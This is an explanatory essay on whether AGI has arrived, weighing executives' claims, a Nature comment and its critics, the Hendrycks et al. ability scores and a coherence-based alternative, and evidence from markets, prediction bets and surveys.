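Gary Marcus defined AGI in a post as flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's, and warned against lowering the standard so that big technology companies could "prematurely declare victory". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the list of ten tasks he later drew up with Miles Brundage includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could do that, although other tasks are more ordinary, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours.

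But a critic can have a good reason to drop a test, because systems sometimes pass without having the ability it is meant to measure. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a Turing test at a live competition despite having almost none of a person's skills, so critics had grounds to distrust the test years before ChatGPT. ARC Prize had warned in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard when it repeated that warning about Astra.

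The same rule can apply to developers and their critics. A company that announces its criterion before the result deserves credit when a model meets it, and a critic who says in advance that a test would be sufficient should accept the outcome. This doesn't bind a critic who only called the test useful.

Huxiu argues instead that the dispute itself shows AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would have ended the argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a reason to doubt this. In the dispute over *Sparks*, people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More evidence about a model cannot resolve that kind of disagreement.

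The paper also tried out one strong claim, that generative models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition:

| What the definition measures | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | yes |
| Position on a scale of capability, such as Google DeepMind's | no |
| A profile of human mental abilities | no |
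| Efficiency at learning new skills | no |
| Replacement of human labour | undecided, for lack of evidence |

These verdicts are one researcher's own scoring, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on learning is the most out of date. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since scored 95.0% on that benchmark. Updated scoring might support Brockman's claim more strongly.

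### Four academics who think AGI is here

The most careful argument that AGI has already arrived came from four researchers who were not launching a model. In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, concluded that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

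They start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Then they remove conditions that no person meets. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, resemble a human brain or surpass humanity. It needs only breadth across many domains and real competence within them.

They also propose judging machines as people judge one another, from behaviour. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

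- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and his colleagues judged that leading models had met the first two. They do not require the third, because hardly any person meets it. They accuse industry leaders of basing standards such as perfect reliability on profit, which they consider at most a product of intelligence. On this view, neither OpenAI's charter nor the $100 billion test measures intelligence itself.

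The comment answers several objections. People also have false memories, so inventing facts does not rule out intelligence. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely by text and synthesized speech, so intelligence does not require an able body. A chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who needed a year, so slow learning does not rule out intelligence either. And a system that only answers questions, like the oracle at Delphi, could be intelligent without having goals.

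#### Replies to the comment

Several philosophers objected in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If controlling a body involves cognitive tasks, a system that cannot do them falls short of the comment's own definition. Chen and his colleagues could avoid this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Google DeepMind does. Will Conner thought Chen and his colleagues had asserted without argument that intelligence does not need autonomy. He found it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. Martin Peterson was sympathetic to the conclusion.

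Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour. A look-up table with a stored answer for every possible input could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence. The example refutes the idea that behaviour defines intelligence. It is a weaker objection to treating behaviour as good evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build such a table and a language model is not one.

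Vannacci (2026) makes a related point in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. People designed language models and know their basic mechanism, which is statistical prediction of the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism already explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He would accept AGI only if a system did things that its known mechanism could not fully explain. But every working machine has a mechanism, and a complete theory of the brain would not show that people are unintelligent. Bergen adds that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, so the known mechanism explains less than Vannacci suggests.

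In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the comment weakens the historical meaning of AGI, which stressed flexibility and reliability in new situations. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. Comparing only the ratings would not have revealed this difference.

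The experiment is good evidence that equal scores do not imply equal judgement. Their case was weaker on mathematics, where they played down early AI proofs as fast recombination of existing techniques applied to isolated problems. OpenAI's October 2026 release, with new results on hundreds of problems, makes that description hard to defend. They also cited an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how firms use AI at least as much as on how intelligent it is.

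The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the comment's question than to its answer. It says the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone could agree that models have a good deal of general intelligence without agreeing that they match people in every area, which is what most companies promise when they promise AGI.

The academics' claim is more informative than Huang's because it comes with a definition and answers to objections. The academics also had less to gain, though a provocative thesis in *Nature* brings attention. But the comment contains no new measurements, so a reader who already knew the models' results learns mainly how a thoughtful person might interpret them.

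### AGI as a percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such interpretation with a score in *A Definition of AGI*. Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio are among the co-authors. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their method borrows from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The method divides intelligence into ten broad abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

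| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | answering questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
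| Long-term memory storage | remembering a user's corrections over time | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | noticing what is missing from an object | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quickly picking the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

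GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. More than half of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and none came from storing new memories. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to score 100% within a year. As of August 2026, their project page still listed only these two models, so Astra has no official score.

A claim on this scale is easier to check than a bare statement that a model has reached AGI. Anyone with access to the model can try the tasks and publish a grade for each ability, which others can dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions, in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. Because people do the grading by hand, two careful graders can still disagree.

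The weights are also a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that others could be reasonable. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse contributes one point, half as much as the whole subject of history. The top score requires high proficiency in every area, so many people with degrees would fall short of it. Chen and his colleagues would say this asks more of a machine than of a person.

The most serious criticism concerns the total. A model with a score of 90% could still be unable to form any new memories, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total that penalizes uneven abilities. It uses a family of averages:

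M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A model with 90% on one ability and 10% on another would score 50%, 30% and 18% on these three averages. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7%, and GPT-5 scores 24%, down from an earlier total of 58%.

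This total reflects the idea that a general intelligence should have no crippling weakness, but it has a technical flaw. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement a hundred times larger would raise that to about 25% without any change in the model. If GPT-5's memory storage score improved from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, while its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

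Fourati supports the stricter total by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different scales to agree.

The memory portion of the AGI score is also the part that conflicts most directly with Brockman's view that written notes can serve as a model's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call similar workarounds, such as feeding a model very long texts, "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. But their own tests measure behaviour, such as whether a system can recall a story after a delay. If Astra passed them with the help of notes, graders would have to decide whether the notes counted. That decision would affect at most 10 of the score's 100 points.

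### How far a claim should move a listener

A listener who cannot test a model has to judge the claim by how the speaker behaves. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has met some criterion (all figures here are illustrative). The company would claim success 90% of the time if the model had met the criterion and 60% of the time if it had not. An outside judge would confirm success 90% of the time if the model had met it and 10% of the time if it had not. The table shows 100 such cases, in 30 of which the model has met the criterion.

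| What the listener hears | Cases where the model met the criterion | Cases where it did not | Chance that it met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company claims success | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| The company claims nothing | 3 | 28 | 10% |
| The judge approves | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| The judge refuses | 3 | 63 | 5% |

The company's claim raises the listener's belief by only nine points, because most of the claims in this example are false. The judge's approval raises it by 49 points, although the model is the same in both rows. The judge only has to be much less willing than the company to approve a failure, and need not be better at spotting success.

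If a company makes claims this readily, its silence is more informative than its announcements. In the example, silence lowers belief by 20 points. OpenAI's decision not to call Astra AGI on its launch page is therefore some evidence that Astra isn't AGI, although a company may also keep quiet because its lawyers advise it to.

The AGI clause would have changed these figures. Suppose that, while the clause was in force, OpenAI had a 20% chance of declaring AGI if it had reached it and a 5% chance if it had not. A declaration would then have raised a listener's belief that OpenAI had reached AGI from 30% to 63%, while silence would have lowered it only to 27%. Listeners can learn more from a claim that is risky to make, but less from its absence.

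Repeated claims by the same person add little evidence. Roytburg counts three declarations of AGI by Huang. If each were independent and as weak as the evidence in the table's first row, the three together would raise a belief from 30% to 59%. They are not independent, because Huang had the same interest in selling chips each time.

Even a perfect judge can confirm only that a model meets the criterion being applied. For example, a listener who becomes 79% sure that an agent could build a short-lived app has learned nothing about whether the agent could run Nvidia.

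### What investors did

Nvidia's shares fell 2% on September 8, the first US trading day after Huang's September post. They had fallen 0.3% after his March claim. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and SoftBank rose 2%.

These movements do not clearly show whether investors believed Huang's claim. OpenAI had launched Astra the previous Thursday, so investors had already had a trading day to react to the model itself. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had risen because Astra put OpenAI back in the technical lead. Investors could welcome a competitive product without believing in AGI. Luria added that traders sold Nvidia shares to buy others because Nvidia was already so dominant.

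The economist Basil Halperin considers stock prices a poor guide to whether investors expect AGI, because better AI might increase profits, or competition might pass most of the benefit to customers. He prefers real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real rates should rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth adds about one point to real rates.

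Real rates had already climbed by three to four points since 2021, and Astra added little to that rise. Halperin attributes some of the earlier increase to spending on data centres. Roytburg also reports Halperin's summary of a study by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin reads this as a sign that the releases disappointed investors. It could also mean that investors became less afraid of a catastrophe, since people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save.

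### Bets on an announcement

Prediction markets have let people bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI. A share pays a fixed sum if an event happens, so its price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Struct lists a market that would pay if OpenAI or an official representative announced by the end of 2025 that the company had created AGI. About 1,000 traders exchanged $358,000. Late trades priced "Yes" at 0.1 cents on the dollar, a one-in-a-thousand chance, and OpenAI made no such announcement that year.

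A later market covered the period to the end of 2029. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed these prices:

| OpenAI announces AGI | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| before 2027 | 15% |
| before 2028 | 26% |
| before 2030 | 44% |

The market's title is about when OpenAI will achieve AGI, but its outcome depends only on whether OpenAI announces it. The market would therefore pay "Yes" on a false announcement and "No" if OpenAI kept a real AGI quiet. The price still limits what a consistent trader can believe about the technology. If OpenAI would announce a real AGI 90% of the time, a 15% chance of an announcement allows at most a 17% chance of real AGI, and less if false announcements are possible.

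Even this narrower question is hard to settle. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he said "we're there" as a personal view. Solflare's rule requires OpenAI to announce AGI and verify the outcome, but leaves unclear whether an executive's personal opinion is enough.

### What researchers and the public expect

Survey results do not depend on what a company chooses to announce, but the wording of the questions affects them heavily. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, and they gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027. Those researchers had not seen o1, multi-day agents or Astra, so their dates are a poor guide to what experts believe now.

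In a more recent survey that Halperin helped run, most respondents, who ranged from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. That would be a large effect for one technology, but it is far below the 5% or 10% growth that Altman and Dario Amodei have discussed. Someone could accept Brockman's claim and still expect only half a point, because a model can match people at computer work long before firms reorganize around it.

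The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of labour, which the researchers gave an even chance of happening by 2116. That is 69 years after their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, although such machines could presumably do every job too.
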